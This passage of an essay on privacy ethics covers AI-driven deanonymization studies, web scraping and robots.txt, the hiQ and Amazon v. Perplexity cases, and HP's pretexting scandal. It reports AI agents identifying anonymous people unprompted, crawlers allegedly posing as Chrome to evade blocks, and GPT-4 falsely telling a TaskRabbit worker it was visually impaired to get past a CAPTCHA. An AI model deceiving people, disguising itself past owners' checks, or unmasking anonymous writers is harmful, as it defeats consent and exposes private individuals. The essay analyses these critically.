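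Effort is an odd basis for privacy. It deters the mildly curious, but a man obsessed with Ingrid may happily spend three weeks searching for facts about her. It also protects people less from those who can afford investigators. It is better to say that people had an interest in obscurity all along, and that the difficulty of searching happened to protect it fairly well. If the interest existed only while searching was difficult, any easier method would abolish it. When searching gets easier, people still have the interest but lose that protection, so they have more need of rules.

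### How easily people can be identified

Lermen, Paleka and colleagues argue in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) that practical obscurity no longer protects people who write online under false names. Computer scientists had long known that a few ordinary facts can identify someone. In 2000, Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, date of birth and sex together could uniquely identify 87% of Americans.

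A rough calculation shows why the figure is so high. Eighty years of birthdays and two sexes give 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations. If the 8,000 people in a postcode area were spread evenly over these combinations, the chance that nobody else shared yours would be (1 − 1/58,400)^7,999, or about 87%. The close agreement with the figure is partly luck, since real postcode areas vary a lot in size.

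Later researchers matched anonymous film ratings from Netflix to named accounts, but they needed tidy data and methods designed for the task. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a similar problem with only general instructions. The agent had to pick one person out of 1,000 from a few slightly inaccurate ratings. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, the older method 56% to 60%, and Claude 4.5 53%. With eight, all of them succeeded at least 97% of the time.

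Lermen and colleagues tested whether AI could identify people from ordinary writing. In one test, they took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had openly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the identifying details, and had an AI agent search the web for each person. They also tested how well language models could match accounts within large fixed collections. In the table, the matching rate is the share of people the system correctly identified, and precision is the share of its answers that were right.

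| Test by Lermen and colleagues | Matching rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 338 Hacker News users, searching the open web | 67% | 90% |
| 987 LinkedIn profiles, matched against about 89,000 Hacker News users | 45% | 99% |
| 9,781 Reddit users, matched across film forums | 2.8% | 99% |
| 33 scientists in partly redacted interviews, searching the open web | 27% | 82% |

An older method reached only 0.1% on the LinkedIn test at the same precision. The agent that searched the web cost between $1 and $4 per person, and Lermen and colleagues think a human investigator could need hours for the same work. The first test produced 25 wrong answers, most of which presumably named real people, so compilation can also harm someone unconnected to the account.

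These rates probably overstate the risk to a careful writer, because someone who links her forum account to her professional profile isn't trying hard to hide and may leave more clues in her posts than a whistleblower would. The risk also depends on how much people write. On the film forums, at 90% precision, the system matched 3% of users who had discussed one film in both places and 48% of those who had discussed at least ten.

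Precision also falls when most of the people sought have no match. Suppose a system correctly names half of the people who have a match and wrongly names 1% of those who don't. If it searches for 10,000 people and only 100 have a match, it will name 50 correctly and 99 wrongly. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a cautious system could still find about 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. That estimate is fragile because it allows only about one wrong name per million people searched, and they tested just 5,000 people without a match.

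In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested newer models in October. They generated 822 artificial interviews from public web pages about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and removed the names. The five best systems each identified about 47% or 48% of the people. Three models identified between 15% and 28% without searching the web, presumably because their training data included information about those people. Six of the systems that could search were right 89% to 97% of the time when they gave a name with high confidence, so a user could discard most of the mistakes by keeping only those names.

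Wen and Li also looked at 1,250 real interviews with the names removed, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true number may be higher, since nobody outside the project knows who the participants were. But the artificial interviews are probably a poor guide to the average person's risk, because most people have less written about them online than someone who invites questions from strangers on Reddit.

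Removing more details gave limited protection. Wen and Li masked the names of places, organisations and the like in a sample of interviews that the systems could identify, and at least one system still identified 85% of the interviews. Instructing the systems to respect privacy worked better, cutting accuracy from 75% to 22% in one comparison. Yet in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the system had already found it. If a user asked who the person was, the search was still an inquiry into her, even though the user never learned the answer.

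Systems can also identify people when nobody has asked them to. Ko and colleagues gave agents harmless analytical tasks involving an anonymous record and a separate source that named the same person. Claude 4.5 linked the two in 16 of 20 cases. A user might ask for a summary of anonymous gym reviews and get Ingrid's full name as well. He is then in much the same position as the guest who overheard the priest. He hasn't wronged her by learning her name, but he would if he then looked up her address.

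## Scraping websites and the question of permission

People who want to combine facts from many websites usually start by scraping them, which means collecting their pages automatically and in bulk. Much like a browser, a scraper requests a page from the site owner's server, and the server sends it back. If the server will send that page to anyone, it is not obvious why a scraper should need further permission.

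Suppose Ingrid's running club posts race results on a public website, and a company copies them all to sell a directory of local runners. The company can say that the pages were open to anyone. The club might object that it had asked companies not to copy them, and Ingrid might object that nobody had asked her permission. The club and Ingrid may also disagree with each other, since the club might welcome a directory that she would hate or forbid copying that she wouldn't mind.

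A website's openness alone is a weak defence for scraping it. An unlocked door invites strangers into a shop but not into a house, because everyone knows what shops are for. A public web page is more like a shop, so its openness is good evidence that the owner lets people read it. But a shopkeeper can still tell a particular customer to leave, and website owners have been trying to turn scrapers away for more than thirty years.

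### How robots.txt works

The usual way of asking is a small text file called robots.txt. The owner puts it at a fixed address on the site, where crawlers (programs that move through the web fetching pages) can read it before anything else. The club's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /results/
Allow: /results/records.html
```

Each group of rules begins with the name of a crawler. GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for gathering training data, and the slash after "Disallow" covers every page, so the club is asking it to fetch nothing. The asterisk stands for every crawler that has no group of its own. The club asks these crawlers not to fetch the results, except for the page of club records. They may fetch that page because, when two rules conflict, the one that matches more of the address applies. If a site has no such file, crawlers may fetch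 anything.

Martijn Koster, who ran an early web directory, proposed robots.txt in 1994, when badly written crawlers were overloading small servers. It remained an informal convention until September 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet, standardised it as RFC 9309. The standard states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". The server doesn't check whether a crawler has read the file, and will send Ingrid's results to a crawler that ignores it. An owner who wants to keep a crawler out has to require a password or block it. Naming a private folder in robots.txt can also reveal its location, since anyone can read the file.

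A website owner's request not to be scraped can still have moral force when nothing enforces it. The owner pays for the server, and crawlers can be expensive. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots made up about 35% of its page views but 65% of its most costly traffic. A company that ignores the request is using the owner's machine against his wishes and partly at his expense, and it needs a better reason than the lack of a technical barrier. But the request doesn't give him authority over the facts on the page, just as a shopkeeper who can send away a rival for blocking the door can't forbid him to remember the prices in the window.

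### Whether AI crawlers comply

Many AI crawlers ignore robots.txt. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI firms for access, found that the share of AI bots' requests to its customers' sites that disregarded the file rose from about 3% at the end of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. Computer scientists at Duke University observed 130 self-declared bots on the university's websites for 40 days while varying the file. They reported in 2025 that bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and that some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file.

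TollBit has a commercial interest in showing that requests don't work. But a list of self-declared bots leaves out any that pose as ordinary browsers, which are probably the worst offenders. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, accused the AI search company Perplexity of doing this. Cloudflare had set up new sites whose robots.txt files barred all bots, and Perplexity still answered detailed questions about them. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's named crawler, requests arrived that looked like Chrome running on a Mac. When Cloudflare gave ChatGPT the same test, ChatGPT read the file and stopped.

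Perplexity disputed the findings and argued that an assistant that fetches a page because a user asked for it is not a crawler. This argument has some merit when a man asks for a clinic's opening hours, since he wants one page, which he could have opened himself. But if he asks for the names and times of every runner in the region, the assistant will burden the club's server and compile the same directory as a crawler would. What the program does on the site seems to matter more than who started it.

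### hiQ v. LinkedIn

American courts have mostly dealt with unwanted scraping under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, which forbids accessing a computer "without authorization". In May 2017 the professional network LinkedIn sent a cease-and-desist letter to hiQ Labs, a small company that scraped LinkedIn members' public profiles. Through one of its products, Keeper, hiQ told employers which of their staff other companies were likely to recruit. LinkedIn warned that further scraping would violate the CFAA. hiQ sued, and a federal judge in California, Edward Chen, ordered LinkedIn to stop blocking it while the case went on.

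The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the order in September 2019. It thought the CFAA was probably aimed at people who get past a barrier such as a password, so LinkedIn could not make a public page off limits just by sending a letter. The judges also worried that letting companies like LinkedIn choose who collects public data they don't own might give them monopolies over information.

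LinkedIn appealed to the Supreme Court, which in June 2021 told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case in light of *Van Buren v. United States*, which it had just decided. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had agreed to look up a licence plate in a police database for about $5,000, in an FBI sting. He was allowed to use the database for police work but not for this. The Court held that he hadn't violated the CFAA. It asked whether the gates were up or down, meaning whether a person can enter a computer system, or a particular area within it. If he can, his reason for entering doesn't matter.

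That is a sensible way to read a criminal statute, since the alternative might make criminals of employees who read the news on an office computer. But it leaves out most of what Van Buren did wrong. If the plate had belonged to a real woman, he would have wronged her by looking her up for a stranger, and his valid password would not have excused him. The Court also left open whether a gate has to be technical or can be a contract or policy.

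In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit ruled for hiQ again, reasoning that a public web page has no access barrier. Both rulings concerned a temporary order, so the court decided only that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether the CFAA applied. But hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's user agreement, which forbade scraping, and in November Chen found that it had breached the agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The parties settled in December. *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, gives the terms as $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

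### Scraping without an account

A contract binds only people who accept it, and only to what it covers. This limited Meta's case against Bright Data, an Israeli company that scrapes websites and sells the results. Bright Data had held Facebook and Instagram accounts, so it had accepted Meta's terms. But in January 2024 Chen, the same judge, ruled that those terms governed the "use" of Meta's services and did not bar scraping public pages while logged out. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped pages that required a login, and it dropped the case the next month.

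Both rulings are reasonable as contract law, but the difference between them has little to do with the people whose pages were scraped. A woman whose public Instagram profile ends up in a dataset has the same complaint whether the scraper was logged in or logged out, and she can't be expected to know how Meta worded its terms.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

AI agents raise a further difficulty because it may be unclear who is entering the site. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI assistant that can shop for the user. If a user tells it to buy toilet paper on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots of her browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. She is logged in to her own account throughout.

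Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not welcome in the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to identify the assistant in the "user-agent" line, the label that browsers send with each request and that the robots.txt groups refer to. In its cease-and-desist letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of passing Comet off as Google Chrome. Amazon also tried and failed to block the assistant, and it sued in November.

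On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the shopper's, relying on a 2016 case in which Facebook had sued Power Ventures, a site that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and told it to destroy the Amazon data the agents had obtained. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold during the appeal and then, on 4 August, lifted it.

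Judge Milan Smith's opinion depended on the meaning of "access". Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court took "whoever" to mean a person. "However advanced the Assistant currently is, it is a tool, not a person," Smith wrote. The one accessing Amazon therefore had to be either Perplexity or the shopper. Following *Van Buren*, the court understood access as entering a system, and it found that Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's, only with the shopper's computer, which communicates with Amazon. So the shopper accesses the store, with the assistant's help. Amazon's claim under California's broader computer-crime law failed for the same reason, since that law also applies to the person who gains access or causes it.

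Amazon had argued that Perplexity could no more disclaim access than an arsonist could blame the postman for his mail bomb. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports Perplexity's objection that this treats its users as mere deliverymen. Perplexity has the better argument here, because a postman doesn't know what is in the parcel, while a shopper who asks for toilet paper knows what is being ordered. But that doesn't show that only the shopper entered. If a tenant brings in a locksmith whom the landlord has banned from the building, the landlord has a complaint against both. The court had to decide who "accesses" a computer under a criminal statute, but moral responsibility for going where one isn't wanted can be shared.

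The court still had good reasons for caution. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court's concern that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity gain access. Courts generally resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. The judges were also unimpressed by Amazon's evidence of harm. Part of it was that the assistant might not find shoppers the best price, but that loss would fall on the shoppers, who can stop using the assistant.

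### Claims the ruling leaves open

The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," and ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result might change if a company controlled its agent more closely or if its servers contacted the website directly. The ruling may therefore be different for an agent that runs in its maker's data centre rather than on the user's laptop. That difference seems morally irrelevant, because Amazon doesn't want the agent in its store and the shopper does, wherever the software runs.

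Amazon can also bring other claims, such as that Perplexity interfered with its property or contracts, or got around its technical protections. The court added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. But those terms bind the shopper, so if she is the one who accesses the store, she may also be the one who breaks them. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) warns readers in its headline that their AI agent can't violate hacking law but they might.

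The legal scholar Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, sees problems whether or not the law enforces whatever owners write in their terms. If it does, people will risk liability for ordinary browsing unless they check the rules of every site they visit. If it doesn't, it ignores a clear request from the owner of the machine, and owners need to be able to keep out attackers. Goldman expects owners to claim more than they need. A reasonable compromise might give an owner's request more weight the more the visitor burdens or endangers the owner, and Comet does very little of either when it buys toilet paper.

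In August Amazon asked the court to reconsider. It argued that owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by powerful agents (MLex, 2026). The worry had some basis, since AI models had recently broken into outside companies' systems during tests, but a shopping assistant in a customer's own account is a poor example of it. The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

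Amazon then made two moves on 21 September that relied on contract law rather than hacking law, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If the accusation is true, it could be serious for Perplexity, which won largely because of what its servers did and didn't do. Amazon also confirmed that it was blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, saying that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can't see people's passwords.

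### Public data in data protection law

In all these cases, a company complained about what someone did to its website. Data protection law instead protects the person the data describes. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information about an identifiable person is personal data even if it is public. A company that scrapes it needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that her interests don't outweigh. The company must normally tell her that it has the data, and she can object or, in many cases, have the data deleted. American law is often more permissive. California's main privacy statute, for instance, doesn't cover most publicly available information.

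A French case shows how different the questions are. In December 2024 France's data protection regulator fined KASPR €240,000. KASPR sold a browser extension that gave customers the contact details of people whose LinkedIn profiles they visited, and it had collected details that some members had chosen to show only to their network. The extension worked in the customer's own browser, much as Comet does. The regulator was asking what those members could expect to happen to their details, so it didn't need to decide who had entered LinkedIn's servers.

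In August 2023, twelve regulators from countries including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom issued a joint statement on scraping. They said that privacy law in most places still applies to publicly accessible personal information, and that social media companies have a duty to protect it from unlawful scraping. A follow-up in October 2024 added that the companies must obey the same laws when they train AI on their own users' data.

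The best-known offender is Clearview AI, an American company that scraped billions of photographs from social networks and other sites. Police officers can upload a picture of a stranger to its search engine and get other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared. A woman who posts a wedding photograph lets her friends see it, and probably some strangers, but she hardly agrees to let the police search for her by her face. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France added a penalty of €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied with the first decision, and the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview maintains that it does no business in the EU and that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. These decisions mean that people keep a claim over photographs of themselves after publication, but the decisions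 have not been enough to get their faces out of the database.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping. The Act is less helpful with agents that carry information from one part of a person's life to another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that it does not adequately protect Nissenbaum's standard of contextual integrity when agents work across personal and professional settings. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, so it may not cover the man who worked out where Ingrid lives, although he wronged her more seriously than a company that only listed her race times.

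### Wronging the owner and wronging the person described

Website owners often say they are protecting their users. LinkedIn told the courts that more than 50 million members had switched on a setting that stops it from announcing changes to their profiles. Some of them presumably didn't want their bosses to notice they were looking for another job, and that concern is a good objection to a product like Keeper. But LinkedIn itself sold recruiters a tool for following changes to members' profiles, and the Ninth Circuit gave the privacy argument little weight. In 2024, when the social network X sued Bright Data, Judge William Alsup remarked that X was happy to let others copy its users' posts as long as it got paid.

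If LinkedIn had sold hiQ a licence, hiQ would have had the right to use LinkedIn's servers, but an employee whose manager learned from Keeper that she was likely to leave would still have had the same complaint, because LinkedIn can waive only its own objection to the scraping. A clause deep in the user agreement would not show that she had waived hers, since hardly anybody who joins a professional network means to let a stranger warn their boss that they might leave.

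A scraper can also wrong a website's owner without wronging the person the data describes. If Ingrid asks an AI assistant to fetch her own times from pages that the club has closed to bots, she has no complaint, though the club may have a small one. The same is largely true when the Comet shopper looks up her own orders. But her account may also hold the addresses of friends she has sent presents to, and if those appear in a screenshot, they go to Perplexity's servers without the friends' knowledge.

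Sometimes a website owner's objection deserves less weight because the scraper is investigating the owner. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) summarises a brief in which the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union warn that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would discourage journalism and research in the public interest. A platform that could forbid all automated collection could stop researchers from finding out whether it treats some users worse than others, even though those users might well want the research to go ahead.

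Website owners are also much better placed to complain than the people described. The club can notice a scraper in its server logs, write to the company and, if it has the money, sue. Ingrid will probably learn about the directory only when a stranger who found her in it contacts her.

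## Lying to obtain information

People sometimes lie to get information that its keeper would refuse to a stranger. Suppose the man who worked out Ingrid's address calls her gym to find out when she will be there on Thursday. He can lie about who he is by telling the receptionist that he is Ingrid's brother. He can give his real name but lie about why he is asking by saying that he has found her purse. Or he can ask when the Thursday class ends without saying why he wants to know.

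The receptionist would tell any caller when the class ends, so his silence hardly wrongs her, though he still wrongs Ingrid by looking for her. But the receptionist doesn't normally tell strangers where members are, though she might make an exception for a brother or someone returning a purse. By lying to her, he gets her to do what she was trying to avoid, so both she and Ingrid have a complaint against him.

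Neither kind of lie is always worse than the other. The lie about who he is is worse if the gym gives out information only to relatives, while the lie about the purse is worse if the gym helps anyone with a good reason. He would also deceive the receptionist by staying silent if she took him for Ingrid's husband and kept talking.

### What Hewlett-Packard wanted to know

Allen thought that Hewlett-Packard (HP) had a legitimate interest in finding the source of its boardroom leaks but used the wrong methods. *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006), the transcript of a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing that September, supports both points. HP's directors discussed plans that could move share prices, and some of what they said kept reaching the press. Patricia Dunn, who became board chair in February 2005, testified that seven of nine directors had told her individually to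 deal with the leaks, although the board never voted on it.

Dunn's predecessor, Carly Fiorina, had already sent the lawyer Larry Sonsini to question each director in private and remind them of their duty of confidentiality, but nobody confessed. A first inquiry under Dunn, from April to August 2005, also failed to find the source. In January 2006 the news site CNET published an article about HP's long-term strategy. According to Dunn, that month's leaks may have moved another company's share price by as much as 8%, so someone might have broken securities law. HP began a second inquiry and put Kevin Hunsaker, its chief ethics lawyer, in charge.

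### Telephone records and a man called Jacob

HP's investigators sought telephone records to find out which directors had been talking to reporters. Ron DeLia, an outside investigator working for HP, ordered the records from a firm called Action Research Group, which got them from smaller subcontractors. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties and Other Equitable Relief* (2006) alleges that investigators posed as the customers when they spoke to telephone companies, and that they opened online accounts using confidential details HP had supplied, including parts of people's Social Security numbers.

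One congressman said HP had compromised the privacy of seven directors, nine reporters, two employees and members of their families. *State files charges in HP private investigation case* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2006) lists among the targets a CNET reporter's father, whose only apparent connection with HP was his son's job.

In January 2006 Anthony Gentilucci, who managed HP's investigations, told Hunsaker by email that investigators rang telephone operators "under some ruse". He wrote that the operator shouldn't give out the records and "is liable" for doing so, but he thought the method was "on the edge but above board". Hunsaker replied, "I shouldn't have asked." Most of the blame belongs to the investigators, who set out to fool the operator and can't excuse themselves by pointing out that they succeeded. Telephone companies do owe their customers careful checks,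 and Broache (2006), in *Pretexting Hearing Turns to Wireless Execs*, reports that members of Congress told them so in September 2006, the day after the hearing on HP.

The investigators also lied to a reporter. They invented a disgruntled HP employee named Jacob and emailed Dawn Kawamoto of CNET under his name. One email carried an attachment with tracing software, which they hoped she would forward to George Keyworth, the director they suspected. The investigators lied about who was writing and did not disclose what the attachment did. Fred Adler, the HP investigator who suggested the tracer, said that it was lawful and that the company had used it to find stolen goods and an at-risk child. But reporters promise to protect their sources, and this plan would have made Kawamoto expose one without knowing it. The team also considered placing undercover clerical workers in the offices of CNET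 and The Wall Street Journal.

HP had milder options. Adler testified that employees sign an agreement letting the company examine data on its network, including email and corporate telephone records. The board could also have shown sensitive papers to fewer people, or asked every director to hand over personal telephone records voluntarily. Refusing such a request can look suspicious, as an exchange at the hearing showed. The committee's chairman, Joe Barton, asked Dunn whether she would give him her records if he called and asked. She said she would, and he said he wouldn't give her his. "I hope that doesn't mean you have something to hide," she replied. But a director who feels pressed to agree at least knows what the company is doing and can argue about it. If HP suspected a crime, it could also have gone to the authorities, who can demand records openly.

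### Who was responsible

Nearly everyone involved could point to somebody else who had said that the methods were legal.

| Person | Part in the inquiry | Grounds for thinking it legal |
|---|---|---|
| Patricia Dunn, chair of the board | Started the first inquiry, agreed to the second and received updates | Assurances from HP's lawyers and investigators |
| Ann Baskins, general counsel | Advised on the second inquiry | Hunsaker's word, as Dunn understood it |
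| Kevin Hunsaker, chief ethics lawyer | Ran the second inquiry | An outside lawyer, who turned out to be DeLia's |
| Ron DeLia, outside investigator | Ordered the telephone records | His lawyer's opinion, which a law clerk had written |
| Larry Sonsini, outside lawyer | Answered a former director's questions afterwards | Reports from Baskins and Hunsaker |

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce had found no opinion other than the clerk's, though Dunn said there was another memo. Sonsini told the former director in June 2006 that the inquiry appeared to be "within legal limits", but he came to the opposite view after his own firm investigated that August.

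The warnings stayed among people involved in the inquiry. In February 2006 Vincent Nye, an HP investigator, wrote to Gentilucci that the way they were getting telephone records was unethical at the least and probably illegal, and asked him to stop. Adler took the same worry to his manager, who raised it with Hunsaker, the man running the inquiry. The answer was that lawyers had approved everything.

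Dunn told Congress that she did not accept personal responsibility for what had happened. She testified that she had thought the records came from public sources, and that she didn't learn until the summer of 2006 that pretexting could mean impersonation. DeLia, however, had told Sonsini's firm that he had no doubt he had discussed impersonation with her in 2005. Even if her account is true, it is a weak defence, because she knew that the investigators were using telephone records, and it is hard to think of a public source for a list of someone's private calls. Clifford would probably say of her, as he said of the shipowner, that she may have been sincere but had no right to her belief on the evidence she had. People who send others to find things out have a duty to ask how they do it, and hiring a subcontractor makes that duty harder to carry out but doesn't remove it.

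Keyworth, Dunn and Baskins all resigned that September. Keyworth, whom the second inquiry had identified as the source, still denied disclosing confidential information without permission. Ten people, including Baskins, Hunsaker and DeLia, refused to answer questions at the hearing. The chief executive, Mark Hurd, apologised for the tactics but said he had not known the details, according to the Honolulu Advertiser.

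In October, California charged Dunn, Hunsaker and three outside investigators with crimes including conspiracy and fraud. A judge dismissed the charges against Dunn in March 2007. Hunsaker and two of the investigators pleaded no contest to one count, which the court agreed to drop once they had done 96 hours of community service. The third investigator, Bryan Wagner, one of the subcontractors at the bottom of the chain, pleaded guilty in federal court and received three months in prison in 2012.

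HP settled California's civil case in December 2006 for $14.5 million. Of this, $13.5 million was for a state fund to investigate privacy cases, $650,000 was for penalties and $350,000 was for the cost of the state's investigation (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2006). HP also agreed to tighten its oversight of internal investigations, but admitted no liability (Ferguson, 2006, *HP Settles Civil Complaint for $14.5M*).

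### The Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act

Several witnesses said the law on pretexting had been unclear. Federal law expressly banned it for financial records but not for telephone records, although California already prohibited getting telephone records by false pretences. Congressman Edward Markey thought general laws against fraud and unfair business practices covered it.

Congress removed the doubt with the Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act of 2006, which became law in January 2007. The Act makes it a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to get confidential telephone records by lying to a telephone company's staff or to a customer, or by entering a customer's online account without permission. It also covers people who buy such records when they have reason to know the records were obtained by fraud. In a chain like HP's, then, a buyer who has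 good reason to suspect fraud can't protect himself by not asking. Police and intelligence agencies are exempt when they act lawfully.

The Act protects only telephone records, so it would not cover the man who rang Ingrid's gym. This limit is probably sensible for a criminal statute with such heavy penalties, since people tell small lies to get information all the time. A daughter who rings a restaurant under a false name to find out whether her parents have booked a table for their anniversary shouldn't risk prison.

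### Whom it is permissible to deceive

Some people may have forfeited their right not to be deceived. In *Espionage, Ethics, and Law*, Fabre (2024) imagines an agent who uses a false identity to befriend guerrilla fighters and learn about a planned attack on his country. She argues that the fighters have lost this right by unjustly threatening other people's fundamental rights. The deception must still be necessary, effective and proportionate to the threat.

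In a harder case, the agent joins a commander's household and also has to deceive the commander's innocent relatives. Fabre originally allowed this only as a side effect of deceiving the commander. The philosopher Lars Christie objected that the relatives are a potential threat, since they might expose the agent, so the agent may deceive them on purpose. Fabre now agrees, and adds that the agent may also deceive them for their own protection, because the commander might punish them if he learned that they had suspected something and kept quiet.

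Neither defence works for lying to the telephone operator. The investigators needed her to believe them, so deceiving her wasn't a side effect. She wasn't a threat either, since the worst she could do was refuse. Lying to someone like her therefore needs a purpose important enough to override her claim to the truth. Finding a kidnapped child would probably qualify. HP's purpose falls far short on Fabre's view, because she allows espionage only to prevent violations of fundamental rights, not for mere economic gain.

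Another problem with using forfeiture to defend lying for information is that whether someone has forfeited a right depends on what he has done, and investigators often lie because they don't yet know that. The HP director who leaked had perhaps lost his claim to his colleagues' honesty, but HP's investigators also obtained records by impersonating the other directors, who had not lost theirs.

In the United States, police generally need probable cause, roughly a fair probability that someone has committed a crime, before they may hold him for questioning. Courts then usually let them lie to him about the evidence. In *Police interrogation and fraudulent epistemic environments*, Hunt (2025) argues that probable cause doesn't by itself justify lies that amount to fraud, by which he means deliberately deceiving a suspect about something material in a way that harms his interests. Hunt would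 let an officer pretend to be sympathetic, but not claim to have found the suspect's blood at the scene when he hasn't. He argues that a confession obtained by fraud isn't voluntary, so courts shouldn't use it against the suspect. He makes an exception for emergencies, such as questioning a kidnapper's friend when a child's life is at risk.

Hunt's main example is Adrian Thomas, whose four-month-old son was dying of septic shock in hospital in 2008. Police questioned Thomas for nine and a half hours, told him falsely that his wife blamed him, and threatened to bring her in if he didn't take responsibility. They also promised that he could go home if he confessed. He confessed, and a court convicted him of murder. New York's highest court later threw out the confession, and a second jury acquitted him after he had spent six years in prison.

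This case shows how dangerous such lies are. But the police later admitted that they had lacked probable cause to arrest Thomas, so it can't show what is wrong with lying to a suspect when the evidence against him is good. Hunt gives a better test, in which police tell a drug suspect that she faces 25 years unless she cooperates, when the real range is three to five. Even if she is guilty, she has given up her right to silence to avoid a sentence that nobody could have imposed.

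Hunt imagines a man who has already confessed to two murders. When police threaten him with a death penalty that the state has abolished, he describes a third murder and says where the body is. Hunt thinks the police should recover the body but that courts should not use the evidence to harm the man. Many people will find that hard to accept, and they could reply that voluntariness comes in degrees.

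The case against lying to suspects is stronger if it starts with those who are innocent. Probable cause leaves a real chance that the suspect did nothing, so an interrogator can't be sure of lying only to the guilty. Hunt cites the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people and found that false confessions account for almost 30% of wrongful convictions. Illinois, Oregon and Indiana have restricted lying to suspects under 18, and Hunt would extend such rules to adults.

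His point about consent also applies to the telephone operator. She agreed to give the records to the customer, and the caller wasn't the customer, so he didn't have her consent.

### Software in disguise

HP's investigators opened online accounts in other people's names, possibly without speaking to an operator. A telephone company asks for a Social Security number to tell its customers from strangers, and it relies on an answer entered online just as it relies on what callers tell its staff. Someone who gives a false answer deceives the company even if no employee sees it. The same is true of a program that disguises itself to get past a website's checks.

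Not every false label is a disguise, however. Most browsers identify themselves to websites as "Mozilla", a nickname for the Netscape browser of the 1990s, because later browsers copied the name to make sure they received the same pages. Some browsers built from the same code as Chrome also identify themselves as Chrome. Website owners know this, so a little-known browser that does it to display pages properly misleads nobody about anything important. But if an owner blocks a crawler by name and it returns under the name Chrome, it gets in only because the owner's system mistakes it for something else. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of doing this, which Perplexity disputed, and Amazon made a similar complaint about Perplexity's shopping assistant.

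A program that doesn't mention that it is automated is more like the caller who asks when the class ends. If a site is open to everyone, whoever runs the program has no obvious duty to disclose that it is automated. That changes when the site's owner asks, for instance with a box that visitors tick to confirm they are not robots. If a program ticks the box to copy ten thousand profiles, whoever runs it is lying about what the owner wanted to know. If a woman has asked the program to buy her one train ticket and is watching it do so, the lie is much smaller, since she is a real customer and the owner probably wants to keep out bulk traffic.

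Creating a fake account goes further, because it means inventing a person. The court that ruled against hiQ in 2022 found that contractors checking hiQ's data had created false identities on LinkedIn. Members of a professional network rely on one another's profiles being real, so a fake one can deceive them as well as LinkedIn. Like HP, hiQ had left this part of the work to outsiders.

Software can also lie to a person directly. In a test that OpenAI described in 2023, its model GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it wasn't and had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle. He had checked who was asking before he helped, as a careful telephone operator does, but the false answer made his check useless.

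## Weighing the wrong of a search against the value of its result

A manager thinks one of her employees is passing the company's plans to a competitor. Like Hewlett-Packard's board, she has good reason to find out, and she can search his work mailbox without lying to anyone. Dismissing him on a hunch may ruin an innocent man, but doing nothing may let the leaks continue. The mailbox also holds messages to his wife and his doctor, though, and he would have grounds to complain if she read them.

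She could compare that wrong with the value of information, meaning how much better she can expect her decision to turn out if she learns the truth first. She would then search only if that value exceeded the expected wrong of searching.

### When the manager should read the mail

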